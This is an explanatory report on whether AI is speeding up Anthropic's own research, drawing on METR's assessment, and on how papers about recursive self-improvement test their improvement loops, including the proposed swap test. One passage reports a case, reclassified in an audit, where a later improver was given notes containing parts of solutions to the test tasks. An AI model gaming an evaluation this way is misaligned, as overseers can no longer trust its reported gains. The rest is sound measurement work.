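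The index measures who does the work, not how fast the work goes. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, Claude now does that part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Research would then take 74% of the time it used to, so it would be only 1.35 times as fast. In reality, Claude also speeds up other work, but people slow down some of the work Claude leads. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. Anthropic also reports that code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote so much of the code.

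### Has the pace of progress increased?

A direct measurement would compare how quickly the models themselves improve. METR attempted this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using eleven weeks of access to internal data, and concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

The main evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the result that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's wider overall range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for the release of Claude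 Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference to having included unreleased models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check how METR weighed it.

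METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI adds 0.8, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. At the low end of METR's range, with the same 80% share, AI makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

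Employees who used the best internal model gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

AI capabilities can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which produce many intermediate steps before they answer. Lorica reports METR's assessment that factors other than AI assistance likely played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

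### Could the loop sustain itself?

A doubled pace isn't necessarily a compounding one. If every researcher at Anthropic had started using good coding agents in one month and nothing had changed since, the pace would have jumped once and stayed there. A pace that rose steadily through the year could have the same average. METR finds that AI's contribution has grown over time, which favours a steady rise, but a year is a short period in which to tell the two apart. Anthropic told investors in its filing that the computing it devotes to internal use "compounds these gains", but this is the company's belief about its own business. The growth figures in the filing could reflect either a compounding loop or a company buying more computers and hiring more people.

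Economists ask whether the loop could keep accelerating on its own. In July 2026, METR announced a paper that models this, and Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham explained its main points. The answer depends on the balance between two effects, which a small calculation can illustrate.

Suppose a laboratory doubles the capability of its models in 12 months. The better models make its research 1.3 times as fast, but the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research because the easier ideas are gone. If nothing else changes, the next doubling takes 12 × 1.5/1.3 ≈ 13.8 months, so progress slows even though the models speed up research.

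Now suppose the laboratory also buys computers and hires researchers, which makes research another 1.3 times as fast. The next doubling then takes 12 × 1.5/(1.3 × 1.3) = 10.7 months. Progress accelerates, which it wouldn't have done without AI, but the acceleration would end if the budget stopped growing. The loop could sustain the acceleration by itself only if better models made research more than 1.5 times as fast.

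METR's finding is compatible with either situation. It rules out *faster* growth in compute as the explanation, but compute kept growing steadily throughout. Settling the matter would require knowing how much each improvement in the models speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion.

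### What papers on recursive self-improvement usually test

Outside the large companies, researchers can inspect a system and run experiments on its improvement loop, but few do. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 114 with an implemented and tested improvement loop. In 90 of these, the researchers call their own system recursively self-improving.

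Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish claims about the product, meaning the final system, from claims about the process that made it. The product receives far more testing:

| Evidence | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks that guided development | 81 of 90 |
| Evaluation on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Two or more independently evaluated runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 |
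| Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim a better improver |

A language model did the first round of this classification, and it overcounted the papers that tested the product on tasks not used in selection. The share was 60% in the full count, but only 45% in a random sample that people also checked.

Independent tasks matter because the best measured score is partly luck, as with ASI-Arch's many designs. Suppose a program tries 99 edits, none of which helps, and keeps an edit whenever the measured score beats the previous best. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if the measurement errors are independent, the program will accept about four edits by luck and its final score will exceed the first by an average of 2.5 standard deviations of the error. On a 200-task benchmark with a standard error of 3.5 points, that is an apparent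 gain of almost 9 points.

In real systems too, progress on the score that guides a loop can differ from progress on an outside test. The audit reports that ECG-RSI's error rate on its own feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. Its gain on seven outside benchmarks was 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third. SEAL's gains also shrank quickly after its first two rounds.

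### Why a rising score can't show a better improver

Even perfectly measured gains don't show that the improver got better, because the system it works on also changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give an example with two starting systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems eight times as good, although the two would do equally well on the same system.

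More rounds of the same kind can't resolve this. The remedy is to try the original and updated improvers on the same system, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng call a swap test. One positive result comes from MetaRSI, whose developers ran the two improvers on separate copies of a released system, with the same budget and with test data hidden from both. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

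Two other results are less clear. STOP, a program that improves its own code for improving programs, got better at this with GPT-4 but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. AIDE² compared an agent that its system had discovered with one that people had designed, using each as the improver in three runs from the same start. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, which the paper calls inconclusive.

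Seven other papers compare a loop whose improver can change with one whose improver stays fixed, as the experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine do. That comparison shows whether letting the improver change is worthwhile in practice. But the two loops soon produce different systems, so the better result may come from a system that is easier to improve rather than from a better improver.

### A test for compounding

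Suppose a coding agent solves 40 of 100 hidden tasks, and an improver edits its code. The improver then works on itself for three rounds, and the researchers save each version. They give each version a fresh copy of the *original* agent, the same number of calls to the same language model and no human help. The hidden tasks play no part in choosing edits, and a fixed program grades them. The table shows two possible outcomes, with gains averaged over several runs:

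| Improver | Gain if returns diminish | Gain if improvement compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 |
| After one round | 6 | 6 |
| After two rounds | 7 | 9 |
| After three rounds | 7.5 | 13.5 |

In both columns, every version is a better improver than the last. The results are identical after one round, so a single swap test can show that the improver has improved but can't show whether the gains compound. The advantage over the previous version shrinks from 2 tasks to 1 to 0.5 in the middle column, but grows from 2 to 3 to 4.5 in the last. That growth can't continue for long with only 60 unsolved tasks, so the benchmark also needs enough difficult tasks to leave room for improvement.

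The copies must differ only in the improver. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reclassified a comparison from SwarmRSI because the later improver came with notes containing parts of solutions to the new tasks. The budget must include failed attempts and human repairs. In one robotics study in the audit, people repaired the surrounding software about twice for every change the system kept, and the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds.

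Researchers could apply this design to language models that do AI research by having an older and a newer Claude each train a small model from random weights, with the same code, data and computing budget and no human advice. Anthropic's test with the training code already follows part of this design, because every Claude model starts from the same code. However, the test measures speed rather than the quality of the trained model, and Anthropic doesn't say whether each Claude had the same computing budget.

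A small trained model couldn't take over the research, so this experiment would test only one step of the loop. Testing the next step would require each Claude to train a successor large enough to do research, and both successors to repeat the task from the same starting point. A single comparison would take at least two full-scale training runs, and ruling out luck would take more.
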